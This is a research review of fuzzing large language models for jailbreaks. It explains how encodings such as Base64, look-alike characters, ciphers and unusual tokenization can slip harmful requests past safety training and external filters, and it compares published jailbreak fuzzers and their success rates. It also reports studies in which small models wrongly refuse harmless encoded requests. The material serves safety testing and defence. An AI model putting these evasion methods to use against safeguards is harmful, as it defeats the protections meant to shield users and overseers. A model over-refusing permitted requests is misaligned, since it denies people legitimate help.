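# Fuzzing language models for encoding-based jailbreaks: methods, coverage and evidence

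## What is fuzzing, and what does it need from the system under test?

Fuzzing tests software by running a program on large numbers of generated inputs and recording which ones make it fail. It dates back to the late 1980s. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field, lists Adobe, Cisco, Google and Microsoft among the companies that fuzz their own products. More recently, researchers have applied fuzzing to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It seems well suited to one weakness of these models, which is that a model may refuse a harmful request in plain text but answer the same request in another encoding. An encoding here is any rewriting that keeps the content but changes the characters, the script or the units the model reads. Nobody can try all such rewritings by hand. Whether a fuzzer can do much better depends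 on what fuzzing requires of its target, which is easiest to see with ordinary software.

Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) gave fuzzing its name in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*. One of them had logged in from home over a telephone line during a storm, and noise on the line put stray characters into the commands. Some programs crashed when they should have printed error messages. The three then wrote fuzz, a program that generates random characters, and used it to test 88 utilities across seven versions of UNIX. Depending on the version, roughly a quarter to a third of the utilities crashed or hung. They deliberately used a coarse rule, under which a program failed if it crashed or looped forever and passed if it ended normally, whether or not its output was right.

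In Manès and colleagues' more general definition, a fuzzer draws inputs from a space that extends beyond what the program's developers expected, and an oracle (a rule or program) determines whether each run broke a stated security policy. The simplest such policy is that the program must not crash.

### A date parser

A small program might read a date written in the form 2026-03-14 and work out the day of the week. It first checks that the input is four digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and two digits, and only then does any arithmetic. A flaw in the arithmetic might make the program crash when given 29 February in a non-leap year.

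Testing with random characters will almost never find that flaw. With 96 characters to choose from, about 1.5 in a trillion random ten-character strings pass the format check, so at 7,000 runs a second the first success would take about three years on average. The Fuzzing Book's *Mutation-Based Fuzzing*, a chapter of an online textbook, works through the same problem for web addresses, where the odds of producing the opening "http://" are one in 96^7, or one in 75 trillion. Random input therefore tests the format check but almost nothing behind it.

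Mutation-based fuzzing avoids this problem by making small changes to a seed, an input that already works. The textbook's basic mutations delete a character, insert one, or flip a single bit. If the seed is 2023-02-28, flipping one bit turns the final 8 into a 9 and crashes the parser. A fuzzer that picks the operation, the position and the bit at random will make that change once in 210 tries on average.

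Grammar-aware fuzzing instead builds inputs from the rules of the format. For the date parser, the rules might allow any four-digit year, a month from 01 to 12 and a day from 01 to 31. Every input then passes the format check, and about one in 490 is 29 February in a non-leap year. Those inputs crash the parser, and the operating system reports the crash, so nobody has to debate the result.

The grammar finds this flaw only because it is slightly too loose; one that produced only real dates would miss it. *Grammar Mutation for Testing Input Parsers* (Bendrissou, Cadar and Donaldson) makes the general point that some parser vulnerabilities are triggered only by slightly invalid inputs. But a grammar can also be too loose to enforce rules that matter. *ELFUZZ* (Chen, Dolan-Gavitt and Lin, 2025) gives the example of C's requirement that a program define a name before using it, which an ordinary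 grammar cannot express. Writing the rules also takes a lot of work. Csmith, which generates test programs for C compilers, has 80,000 lines of code.

### The coverage-guided loop

Mutation and grammars settle where inputs come from. Coverage guidance settles which of them are worth keeping. Coverage means the part of a program's code that a test executes, usually counted in lines or branches, and a coverage-guided fuzzer keeps an input for further mutation when that input exercises code that no earlier one reached. The best-known fuzzer of this type is AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), first released in 2013. Its loop runs roughly as follows:

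1. The tester supplies a pool of seeds and inserts small counters at the branches of the program.
2. The fuzzer chooses a seed from the pool.
3. It mutates the seed, often several times over, into a new input.
4. It runs the program on the new input while the counters record which branches the run takes.
5. The oracle checks the run. After a crash, the fuzzer saves the input as a finding.
6. If the run reached new code, the input joins the pool as a seed. If not, the fuzzer normally discards it.
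7. The fuzzer returns to step 2 until the time or the budget runs out.

Most of a fuzzer's efficiency comes from step 6. The Fuzzing Book's *Greybox Fuzzing* demonstrates this with a toy function that checks the first four characters of its input one after another and crashes only if they are "bad!". A random four-character string matches about once in 85 million tries. A fuzzer that keeps its partial successes can find the "b" first, then the "a", and so on. Once it is changing the right position, each try has a one in 96 chance of finding the next character. The numbers of tries needed for the four characters therefore add up instead of multiplying.

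Starting from the seed "good", two fuzzers in the chapter each ran 30,000 inputs through this function, which took a little over four seconds. The fuzzer without coverage feedback reached two of the function's statements, and the coverage-guided one reached four. The coverage-guided fuzzer's final pool held "good", "bo", "baof" and "bad4u". Each input is closer to the crash than the one before, though the last is still one character short.

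The choice of seed in step 2 matters as well. A fuzzer that spends all its time on seeds that have paid off so far may miss a neglected one that would pay better. AFLFast, a descendant of AFL, favours seeds whose path through the program few other inputs have taken. The textbook's simplified version gives a seed *s* the weight

e(s) = 1 / f(p(s))^a

where p(s) is the path that *s* takes, f counts how many generated inputs have taken that path, and the exponent *a* sets how strongly the fuzzer prefers rare paths. With *a* equal to 1, a seed on a path seen ten times gets a thousand times the weight of a seed on a path seen ten thousand times. In a 24-hour comparison that Manès and colleagues cite, AFLFast found three bugs that AFL missed and was on average seven times faster on six bugs that both found.

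Grammars and coverage serve different purposes, so a fuzzer can use both. In *Grammar-Aware Coverage-Guided Fuzzing with Grammarinator and AFL++* (2026), Hodován and Kiss tested such a combination on JerryScript, a program that runs JavaScript code. They compared five fuzzers, running each five times for 48 hours. Their own fuzzer, which mutates existing test files according to a grammar and keeps those that reach new code, achieved the highest coverage and found the most distinct crashes. Surprisingly, the fuzzer with the lowest coverage was also grammar-based and coverage-guided, but it could not read existing test files and had to generate its own seeds. It did worse than fuzzers with no grammar. Good seeds helped more than knowledge of the format on this target, but Hodován and Kiss tested only one target and did not measure separately how much each part of their design contributed.

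### What the fuzzer can see

Testers also classify fuzzers by their access to the target. A black-box fuzzer observes only the program's inputs and outputs. A white-box fuzzer analyses the program's internals, typically by treating the input as an unknown and solving for values that would send execution down a chosen branch. For the toy function above, it could derive "bad!" from the code. This analysis is slow, so grey-box fuzzers use partial information that is quick to collect, such as the branch counters in AFL. Manès and colleagues acknowledge that the borders between the three are not always clear.

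Black-box access is the weakest kind of access and often the only kind available. *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) notes that black-box fuzzers struggle to reach high code coverage because random mutation is very unlikely to satisfy a narrow condition deep in a program. A tester who can reach a commercial language model only through its public interface has the same problem. Software testers call readings taken from inside the target during a run grey-box feedback, but when the target is a language model, this is usually called white-box access.

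### The language model as a target

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Tokenization first splits the text into the units the model processes, called tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or single characters. *LLAMAFUZZ* (Zhang, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes one common method, byte-pair encoding, which breaks strings missing from its vocabulary into smaller pieces. An everyday word may therefore be a single token, while an unusual spelling of it becomes several. The model uses the sequence of tokens to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software around the model picks a token, appends it and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

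Without further training, a model would continue a harmful request as readily as any other. Developers therefore add safety training, which teaches the model to recognise and refuse harmful requests. Companies that run models as a service often add external filters, which are separate programs that block requests before they reach the model or answers before they reach the user. A tester working from outside may not be able to tell which of these layers stopped a request.

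A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. *NeuronFuzz* (Xu, Roslan and colleagues, 2026) describes jailbreak fuzzing as following the same loop as software fuzzing. The seeds are existing prompts, mutation rewrites them, the model replaces the program, and the oracle that checks the answer is a set of rules, a classifier or a second language model. Several research groups have published fuzzers that work this way.

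Most of them report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which the oracle judges at least one attempt a success. If 50 of 200 requests yield at least one success, the ASR is 25 per cent. The ASR depends heavily on the query budget, the number of attempts allowed per request, and is hard to interpret without it. If every attempt had an independent one per cent chance of success, the expected ASR would be one per cent with a single attempt per request and 63 per cent with a hundred.

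Unlike the date parser, a language model has no step that rejects malformed input. Its tokenizer accepts almost any string, and the model produces some reply, even to gibberish. A tester who sends a request in an unusual encoding therefore has to find out whether the model understood it, and a reply in fluent English is not enough to show that it did.

### Where the analogy strains

Software fuzzing assumes, first, that runs are repeatable and take little time and compute. Zhang and colleagues say that grey-box fuzzers process hundreds or even thousands of inputs per second. They used a language model to write mutations for a software fuzzer, and it was so much slower than the rest of the loop that they gave it a separate queue to avoid delaying the other work. When the model is the target, every test has to wait for it. Xu and colleagues note that generating an answer token by token takes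 far more compute than reading the prompt, and that a judge model may add to the total. At one second per answer, the 30,000 inputs in the textbook example would take more than eight hours. Parallel hardware would shorten that time but wouldn't lower the total cost.

Tests are also harder to repeat on language models. Miller and colleagues let users fix the starting number of their random generator, so that anyone could send the same characters again and expect the same crash. Even in ordinary software the crash does not always recur, because some faults depend on timing or on what the program did earlier. Variation is normal with language models, because services usually pick each next token partly at random. The same prompt can therefore be refused on one run and answered on the next, so a single success or refusal may be a fluke. With few runs and noisy results, it is hard to compare two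 fuzzing campaigns fairly or to decide when a tester has done enough.

The date parser's crash was also unmistakable, but a safeguard's failure produces no such clear signal. The model returns text, and a person or an automated judge has to decide whether that text gives real help with the harmful request, misses its meaning or only sounds compliant. Errors in this oracle make the reported success rates wrong, so testers need a reliable way to recognise a failed safeguard before those rates mean much. The weak signal also makes the search harder. Xu and colleagues observe that a well-defended model refuses most mutated prompts, and all those refusals carry the same label, so the fuzzer cannot tell which prompts came close to succeeding. The black-box fuzzer had the same problem with "bad!", and this gives researchers a reason to look inside the model for better guidance.

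Coverage is the remaining difficulty. Program code has a finite number of lines and branches, and a tester can record which ones a run executed. Even for code, coverage is only a proxy for finding bugs. Manès and colleagues cite a report in which 1% more code coverage went with 0.92% more bugs found, a close but empirical relation. Comparing total coverage can also mislead. Chen and colleagues describe two test-input generators for a small bracket-checking program. One covers six lines and the other eleven, but the first still reaches code that the second misses.

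Counting executed lines is not a useful measure of coverage for a neural network. Every prompt passes through the same layers and the same arithmetic, so line coverage would be nearly complete after the first test, whether the model refused or complied. Prompts differ in the values the network computes, and there is no natural list of values for tests to cover. A tester has to decide what should count as coverage, for example which neurons respond strongly to an input, and then check whether tests with higher coverage find more failures.

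## Why can the encoding of a request change a model's response, and how large is the space of encodings?

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text that includes many languages, program code, misspellings and data in odd formats. Safety training comes later and uses far fewer and less varied examples. The model may therefore be able to read a form of text in which it was never trained to refuse harmful requests. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls this mismatched generalisation, because the model's ability to follow instructions carries over to the unusual form but its habit of refusing harmful ones does not.

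Wei and colleagues' main example was Base64, which writes any data using 64 common characters. Email programs use it to send attachments, and large models probably learn it during pretraining. Wei and colleagues thought it unlikely that safety training had also included Base64 requests, but their evidence was indirect because the leading models were proprietary. They also described a second weakness, competing objectives, which prompts can exploit even in plain text by setting the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse.

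### The model has to be able to read the text

Mismatched generalisation only matters if the model can decode the request. Wei and colleagues sent 32 harmful requests to several models from 2023 and labelled the replies by hand as refusals, on-topic answers or unclear. In one Base64 test, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered fewer of the requests than GPT-4, the stronger model, only because it couldn't read them. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3 per cent and gave unclear replies to 91 per cent. GPT-4 gave no unclear replies and answered 34 per cent, compared with 3 per cent in plain text.

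It helps to split the outcome into two factors:

P(harmful answer) = P(model decodes the request) × P(model does not refuse, given that it decoded the request)

Greater capability raises a model's exposure to encoded requests when safety training lags behind it, but not necessarily otherwise. For example, a hypothetical model that decodes 10 per cent of encoded harmful requests and refuses none of those gives harmful answers to 10 per cent of all encoded requests. A second model that decodes 90 per cent and refuses half of those gives harmful answers to 45 per cent. If the second model instead refuses 95 per cent of what it decodes, it gives harmful answers to only 4.5 per cent.

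Later studies observed both factors. Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, found that small open models misunderstood about two-thirds of the requests in an encoded wrapper and gave harmful help with almost none of the requests. *Three Minds, One Legend* (2025) reports that, on a reasoning model from 2025, the success rate first rose and then fell as stacked ciphers made the text harder to recover. It also reports that the model's reasoning mode made it more vulnerable to all but the simplest cases.

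### Encodings can also make a model refuse too much

The 2023 account predicts that models will refuse fewer requests when they are encoded, but small open models sometimes refuse more. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, gave four such models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, both in plain text and with look-alike characters from other alphabets. In plain text, Llama 3.1 8B refused 92 per cent of the harmful requests and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. With the look-alike characters, it refused 99 per cent of both, so its refusals no longer depended on whether a request was harmful.

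Part of this effect comes from the wrapper, the few words that tests of this kind usually add to announce the encoding and ask the model to work with it. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues put the same wrapper around plain text, Llama's refusals of harmless requests rose from 10 to 83 per cent. On Qwen 2.5 7B the wrapper made almost no difference, and the altered characters caused the effect. A second alphabet had a weaker effect on Llama, so the outcome depends on both the model and the encoding. What a model has learned about refusing plain-text requests does not fully carry over to encoded ones, so it can refuse harmless requests or answer harmful ones.

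More training of the usual kind does not seem to close the gap between plain and encoded text. Tülu 3, an open model, has a public copy from each stage of the training that follows pretraining. Between the first copy and the last, the difference between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from 55 to 80 percentage points in plain text and from 20 to 46 with look-alike characters, so encoded text stayed about 35 points behind. This is a single model family, though, and only one of the three encodings passed all of the study's quality checks.

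### Four levels at which the form can vary

A request can vary in its characters, in a reversible encoding of the whole text, in its language or script, or in where the tokenizer splits it.

The same text can be written with different characters because Unicode, the standard that gives each character in the world's writing systems a number, contains letters that look the same but have different numbers, such as the Latin and the Cyrillic "a". It also contains invisible characters and several decorative alphabets. A person may see no difference, but the tokenizer receives different input and usually produces different tokens. If each of the 40 letters in a sentence has one look-alike, there are 2^40 ways to write it, or about 1.1 trillion. The substitutes can also have unintended effects on the reply. Maddula found that Llama 3.1 8B put Cyrillic text into its replies to 23 of 300 English requests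 containing look-alikes.

A reversible encoding rewrites the whole text by a rule that anyone who knows it can undo. Base64, Morse code and simple letter ciphers are examples. Most are hard for a person to read, and a model has to recover the content before it can help with the request or refuse it for the right reason. There are too many of these encodings to list, since a cipher that replaces each letter according to a fixed table has 26! possible tables, about 4 × 10^26, though a model could read very few of these unaided.

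Translation changes the language of a request, while transliteration changes only its script. Translation is not strictly reversible, since translating a sentence back rarely restores the exact words. Wei and colleagues noted claims that safety training generalises across languages, but the Base64 results made them cautious about how far it would generalise. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), which classifies jailbreak techniques to help detect them, warns that languages with little training data can make safety filters much less effective. These levels also overlap in its categories, which list look-alike characters under both surface obfuscation, which leaves the text readable to a person, and linguistic encoding, alongside rare languages and Base64.

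Token boundaries are the least visible level, because the characters stay the same. A tokenizer always cuts a given string in one way, the canonical tokenization, but its vocabulary usually allows others. Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Adversarial Tokenization*, give the example of "tokenization", which the Llama 3 tokenizer cuts into "token" and "ization", although "token", "iza" and "tion" would also be valid. A string of *n* characters has *n* − 1 gaps where a cut could fall, so it has at most 2^(*n*−1) tokenizations, or 2,048 for this 12-letter word. The true number is lower, because every piece has to be in the vocabulary, but it still grows exponentially with the length of the text. An ordinary chat interface accepts text and applies its own tokenizer, so noncanonical tokenization mainly concerns people who run a model themselves.

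In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three models on 20 benchmarks and found that they performed surprisingly well when text was split into tokens in unfamiliar places. With random noncanonical splits, Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93 per cent of its normal performance, Llama 3.1 8B kept 88 per cent and OLMo 2 7B kept 73 per cent. When every character was its own token, the figures were 91, 79 and 62 per cent. This ability appears during instruction tuning, the stage in which a model learns to answer requests instead of continuing text. Before that stage, models seem to treat the unusual splits as spelling mistakes and imitate them until their output becomes incoherent. Afterwards, they treat the request and the answer as separate turns and reply in normal prose.

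Those benchmarks were in English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, ran similar tests in 27 languages. When text was split into tokens at random, performance fell on average by 24 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, 11 per cent for Qwen3 8B and 10 per cent for Gemma 3 12B. The losses were larger in languages that the tokenizer already cuts into many small pieces. Several languages, including Tamil and Bengali, were left out of the main comparison because one of the tokenizers already splits them almost character by character. Changing the language of a request therefore also changes how sensitive the model is to its tokenization, so a tester cannot treat the two as independent.

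A new tokenization threatens safety if it weakens a model's refusals more than its understanding. Geh and colleagues argue that safety training changes a model's behaviour mainly around the canonical tokenization. On three small open models, they found that as the tokenization moved further from the canonical one, the models lost the meaning of a text only gradually and gave harmful help more often. This is another case of mismatched generalisation, though here the text looks unchanged to a human reader.

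Tokenization also causes glitch tokens, which are entries in a tokenizer's vocabulary that the model cannot handle properly. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, tested 182,517 tokens from the vocabularies of seven models by asking the models to repeat each token, spell it and give its length. They counted a token as a glitch if a model failed any of the three tasks, and found 7,895, about 4 per cent. In one case, someone asked an older OpenAI model about the game studio Nitrome. Deleting a space merged "The" and "Nitrome" into a single token, and the model answered about curry.

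That question was harmless, and the failure was unrelated to safety training. An encoded jailbreak relies on the model's ability to process the text correctly, which a glitch token disrupts. A fuzzer that flagged replies only for being strange would not distinguish glitch-token failures from jailbreaks.

### Why a filter and a model may read the same text differently

Many services use external filters, which are often smaller and cheaper to run than the model they guard. Wei and colleagues pointed out that a filter unable to decode Base64 cannot flag a Base64 request, however well it recognises harm in plain text. They concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a principle they called safety-capability parity. A filter built on a different model may also have a different tokenizer, in which case the two receive different tokens for the same request.

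*Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested two open filters, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on 100 harmful requests in each of 19 encodings. The language model underlying one filter could not decode 12 of the encodings, and the model underlying the other could not decode 14. On genuine ciphers, neither filter blocked more than 2 requests in 100. On one encoding, however, Llama Guard 3 blocked 85 of the 100 requests while WildGuard blocked none.

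A filter can pass a harmful request because it failed to decode the text, or because it decoded the text and still misclassified it. Developers need to know which happened, since more training on verdicts might correct a misclassification but cannot help with text the filter is unable to decode. Zhang, Feng and colleagues tried to tell the cases apart with a probe, a simple classifier that looks for signs of harmful content in a network's internal values. For one encoding that leaves the letters intact, they estimate that Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard each represented the harmful content of 7 or 8 requests in 100 and still passed them. Both filters block most harmful requests in that encoding.

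The probe could establish little else. An ordinary significance test suggested that it worked on 17 of the 19 encodings for one filter and 12 for the other. After the researchers controlled for text length and several other artefacts, only 3 encodings remained for the first filter and 4 for the second, none of them ciphers. They therefore report the ciphers as unmeasured rather than claiming that the filters could not read them.

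Probes attached to the main model also depend on whether that model can read the encoding. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) tested probes for harmful intent on Llama 3.1 with five character-level ciphers. The probes scored about 60 per cent on the ciphers and 99.9 per cent on plain text, on a scale where 50 per cent is guessing. The paper's explanation is that the model could not interpret the ciphers, so its internal values contained no sign of harmful intent for the probes to detect.

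Ball, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some language models no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The theorem doesn't estimate how often a filter in ordinary use will miss an ordinary encoding. The only evidence on that comes from measurements like the ones above.

### Counting the encodings

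Reversible encodings are the easiest to count, because a program can apply and undo them. Huang (2024), in *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions*, defined an invertible transformation as a fixed rule *f* for rewriting a string, together with an inverse *f*⁻¹ such that

f⁻¹(f(s)) = s

for any text *s*. Huang tolerated small losses that leave the content alone, such as capitals turning into lower case. A composition applies several transformations in a row, and its inverse undoes them in the opposite order:

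g(s) = f₃(f₂(f₁(s)))

g⁻¹(t) = f₁⁻¹(f₂⁻¹(f₃⁻¹(t)))

Huang collected 20 transformations. If repeats are allowed, they give 400 ordered pairs and 8,000 ordered triples, and each added transformation multiplies the number of sequences by 20. Testing 320 requests with every triple on a single model would take 2.56 million prompts, or about a month at one second per answer.

These totals count recipes, and several recipes can produce the same encoding. Huang's set includes operations that reverse the whole text, the letters within each word, and the order of the words. Applying the last two together has the same effect as the first, and applying the first twice restores the original text. In other ways the totals are far too small, because the set fixes details that could vary, such as how far a cipher shifts the alphabet, and has no translations or changes to token boundaries. So 8,000 is the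 count for one catalogue at one depth, not an estimate of the whole space.

### Why testing one encoding at a time falls short

Before testing compositions, Huang tested each of the 20 transformations alone on Claude and GPT-4o models from 2024, using 320 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. Each model received every request once per transformation, with random sampling turned off, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether the answers were harmful. Many of the transformations did poorly. Huang then counted a request as a success if at least one of the 20 transformations had worked. On every model, this combined success rate was much higher than that of the best single transformation.

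The size of that jump depends on how much the successes overlap. If 20 transformations each succeed on 5 per cent of requests, the combined rate is 5 per cent when they all succeed on the same requests, 64 per cent (1 − 0.95^20) when their successes are independent, and 100 per cent when their successes never overlap. A combined rate far above the best single rate means different transformations succeed on different requests. Huang drew the same conclusion and saw it as the worst case for developers, who may need a separate defence for each transformation.

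Some of the jump may be an artefact. The combined rate allows each request 20 attempts instead of one, and the judge can make a mistake on each. If the judge wrongly marked one per cent of attempts as successes, and its mistakes were independent, about 18 per cent of requests would count as successes even if no attempt had worked. Huang's prompts also explained the encoding to the model, so the rates reflect the encoding and the explanation together. Zhang, Xu and colleagues later separated the two with their wrapper test. These problems affect the size of the combined rate, but they probably don't account for all of its lead.

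A tester who tries encodings one at a time and reports a separate success rate for each will therefore underestimate how many requests can get through in some form. Twenty encodings may each have a low success rate but together succeed on most of the benchmark. Recording which requests succeeded under each encoding would show the overlap, which an average for each encoding does not. A good result on a fixed list is also weak evidence about encodings that are not on it. When Huang drew compositions at random, with a similar number of attempts per request, the success rates were comparable to those of the full set of single transformations, so an arbitrary combination worked about as well, on average, as a familiar encoding.

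### Order constraints and grammars

Some orderings of the 20 transformations don't make sense. Transformations that operate on words can't follow one that turns the text into binary digits, and those that wrap the text in a document format belong at the end. Huang added light constraints of this kind to the sampling and reports that thousands of compositions of two or three steps remain. Such constraints can remove many compositions and still leave too many to manage. If three of the 20 transformations could only come last, for instance, 340 of the 400 pairs and 5,780 of the 8,000 triples would remain.

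Huang's constraints on the order of operations could be used to build a grammar, but they guarantee less than the date parser's grammar, which produced only dates that passed the format check. The constraints only remove combinations that make no sense as text operations, so a composition that obeys them all may still be unreadable to the model.

*h4rm3l* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) came closest to a grammar over encodings. It defined a formal language whose programs chain text transformations, and used an automated search to generate new programs against models from 2024. This is program synthesis, though, and the language's rules determine only whether a program is valid. A model may be unable to read the text that a valid program produces.

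No published work appears to run a full grammar-aware fuzzer over encodings. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) names four fuzzers built for language models. FuzzLLM, LLM-Fuzzer and TurboFuzzLLM fill in or mutate prompt templates, and PAPILLON applies mutations chosen to suit each question. All four vary the wording around a request much more than the way the request itself is encoded. A likely obstacle is that a grammar-aware fuzzer needs a specification, such as the written rules for a date format, and nobody has one for the encodings that a given model can read. Those encodings have to be found by testing, and they differ even between models of similar size. The base models of the two filters, for example, could not read 12 and 14 encodings respectively.

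## What have the published LLM fuzzers tested and found?

Most fuzzers built for language models follow the design of *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which uses a loop modelled on AFL to generate variants of hand-written jailbreak prompts. Yu, Lin and colleagues observed that hand-written prompts soon stop working. One succeeded on a version of ChatGPT from early 2023 and failed on its successor, but an altered copy succeeded on both. They automated the process because writing new variants by hand for every release would take too much work.

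GPTFuzzer's seeds are 77 jailbreak templates that people had already written, each with a gap where any request can go. A second language model mutates a template by rewriting it. GPTFuzzer then puts a request into the gap, sends the prompt to the target and passes the reply to the oracle, a small classifier that labels it harmful or not. GPTFuzzer adds the template to the pool if the reply is labelled harmful and discards it otherwise. This label is the fuzzer's only feedback. Later tools change one or more of these parts but mostly keep the loop. FuzzLLM, also from 2023, uses prompt templates too.

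Yu and colleagues first sent 100 harmful requests to three models using the seeds alone. On ChatGPT and Vicuna 7B, at least one seed worked for every request, so fuzzing could not raise the success rate. On Llama 2 7B, no seed worked for 46 of the requests. GPTFuzzer then succeeded on 43 of those 46, with up to 500 queries for each. It succeeded on all 46, after about 22 queries on average, when the pool held only the five strongest seeds, and on 21 when the pool held only seeds that had never worked on Llama 2. The choice of seeds made a large difference, as it had in Hodován and Kiss's tests on JavaScript.

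Yu, Lin and colleagues made the test harder for their next version, *LLM-Fuzzer* (2024), by choosing 100 requests on which all 77 seeds had failed. With 500 queries per request, the fuzzer succeeded on about 97 of the requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 90 on Llama 2 7B, averaged over five runs. They also tested the five best templates from a separate search on 12 models not used in that search. On seven of these models, at least one of the five templates worked for more than 80 per cent of requests. The templates did worst on Gemini 1.0.

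### Which seed to mutate next

A fuzzer with a pool of seeds has to choose between mutating one that has done well and one it has hardly tried. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among several slot machines with unknown odds. Playing a machine that has paid well leaves fewer plays for finding out whether another pays better.

A standard rule for such problems is UCB (upper confidence bound). GPTFuzzer's version gives each seed the score

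score = r̄ + c √(2 ln N / (n + 1))

where r̄ is the seed's average reward so far, *n* is how often the fuzzer has chosen it, N is the total number of choices, and *c* sets how much weight goes to untested seeds. The fuzzer picks the seed with the highest score.

Suppose the gambler has played machine A 60 times and won 18 times, an average of 0.30, and played machine B four times and won once, an average of 0.25. With *c* at 0.5, A scores 0.30 + 0.18 = 0.48 and B scores 0.25 + 0.64 = 0.89. The rule picks B because four plays are too few to judge it by. B's bonus would shrink with more plays, and if B kept winning a quarter of the time, the rule would return to A after about 38 plays of B. With *c* at 0.05, the rule would pick A straight away.

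Every success adds a seed to the fuzzer's pool. Yu and colleagues found that as the pool grew, UCB kept returning to the descendants of a few early successes. Their own selection rule, MCTS-Explore, is a variant of Monte Carlo tree search. It arranges the seeds in a tree, with each new template below its parent, and spreads its choices more evenly over the branches.

In the 2024 tests on Llama 2 7B, the best five templates together succeeded on 56 per cent of requests when the fuzzer chose seeds at random, 82 per cent with UCB and 85 per cent with MCTS-Explore. The standard deviation over five runs was about 3.6 points, so MCTS-Explore's small lead over UCB could be chance, but its lead over random choice is far too large to be.

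Gohil (2025), in *JBFuzz*, found that the selection rule mattered less on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Four of five rules, including random choice, succeeded on all 100 requests within 1,000 attempts. Those four needed between 435 and 624 attempts, but these totals are a poor way to compare the rules. JBFuzz draws a request at random for every attempt, so drawing all 100 at least once would take 519 attempts on average even if every attempt succeeded. The share of attempts that succeeded is a better measure. It was 67 per cent with random choice and between 82 and 90 per cent with the other three of those rules, so good selection saved queries on an easy target without changing the final success rate.

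The number of queries a fuzzer uses on each template can matter more than which seed it picks. *TURBOFUZZLLM* (Goel, Wu and colleagues, 2025) allowed 4,000 queries for 200 requests. GPTFuzzer tries each new template on every request, so 4,000 queries cover only 20 templates. TurboFuzzLLM drops a template once it has failed on a tenth of the requests, so it can test as many as 200 bad ones. It succeeded on 98 per cent of requests on GPT-4o, but on only 31 per cent without this shortcut.

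When tree search replaced TurboFuzzLLM's bandit rule for choosing templates, the rate fell to 72 per cent. But removing both that rule and a similar one for choosing mutations gave a rate of 76 per cent, so differences of a few points in these tests probably mean little.

### The later fuzzers

TurboFuzzLLM, from Amazon Web Services, keeps GPTFuzzer's workflow and adds more kinds of mutation. JBFuzz uses new seeds and a much faster mutation method that needs no language model. Its attack success rate averaged 99 per cent across nine models. On Gemini 2.0, 97 per cent of individual attempts succeeded, which suggests that the seeds were already strong and little searching was needed.

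PAPILLON starts with an empty seed pool and gets its first seeds from a preliminary round of attempts. *Papillon* (2024), published at USENIX Security in 2025, reports success on 80 per cent of requests against GPT-4, with 100 queries per request. For Gemini Pro, it reports 74 per cent in the abstract and 82 per cent in the main results.

The two fuzzers from 2026 depart further from the original. *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) presents TriageFuzz, which uses a second, open model to estimate how likely the target model is to refuse a prompt. This can work because models tend to refuse the same prompts. When the researchers ranked prompts by each model's internal tendency to refuse, the rank correlation between most pairs of models was close to 0.9. TriageFuzz succeeded on 84 per cent of requests to GPT-4o within 25 queries.

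In *TEMPLATEFUZZ*, Shen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) varied the chat template, the formatting that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and left the request unchanged. Badly altered formatting can make a model produce only repetitive text, so they also measured accuracy on 1,140 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.1 per cent, whereas an earlier method that deleted the formatting lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy by about 30 per cent.

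| Fuzzer | Year | Access needed | Feedback used | Models tested | Query budget | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | 2023 | Black-box | Past success | 12, of which 9 only with finished templates | 500 per request | Llama 2 7B: 43 of 46 requests that had resisted every seed |
| LLM-Fuzzer | 2024 | Black-box | Past success | 15, of which 12 only with finished templates | 500 per request | GPT-3.5 Turbo: 97%; Llama 2 7B: 90% |
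| PAPILLON | 2024 | Black-box | Past success | 7 in the main test | 100 per request | GPT-3.5 Turbo: 90%; GPT-4: 80% |
| TurboFuzzLLM | 2025 | Black-box | Past success | 6 in the main test | 4,000 for 200 requests | GPT-4o: 98% |
| JBFuzz | 2025 | Black-box | Past success | 9 | 1,000 for 100 requests | Average: 99% |
| TriageFuzz | 2026 | Black-box, plus an open second model | Estimated tendency to refuse | 9 | 25 per request for the headline result | GPT-4o: 84% |
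| TemplateFuzz | 2026 | Control of the chat template; prompts alone for commercial models | Past success and accuracy on ordinary questions | 17 | 100 templates, each tried on 520 requests | Average for 12 open models: 98%, using the best five templates |

The percentages in the last column don't rank the fuzzers, because the tests differ in their requests, judges and budgets. The budget alone can make a large difference. When Shen and colleagues reran GPTFuzzer on Llama 2 7B, it succeeded on 8 of 50 requests with 50 queries per request and on 15 with 100.

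Gohil reports that JBFuzz needed about one fifty-ninth as many queries as LLM-Fuzzer on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Part of that gap may come from JBFuzz being tested on easier requests. The LLM-Fuzzer figure comes from a test on requests for which all 77 seeds had failed, and Gohil describes no such filter for JBFuzz's requests.

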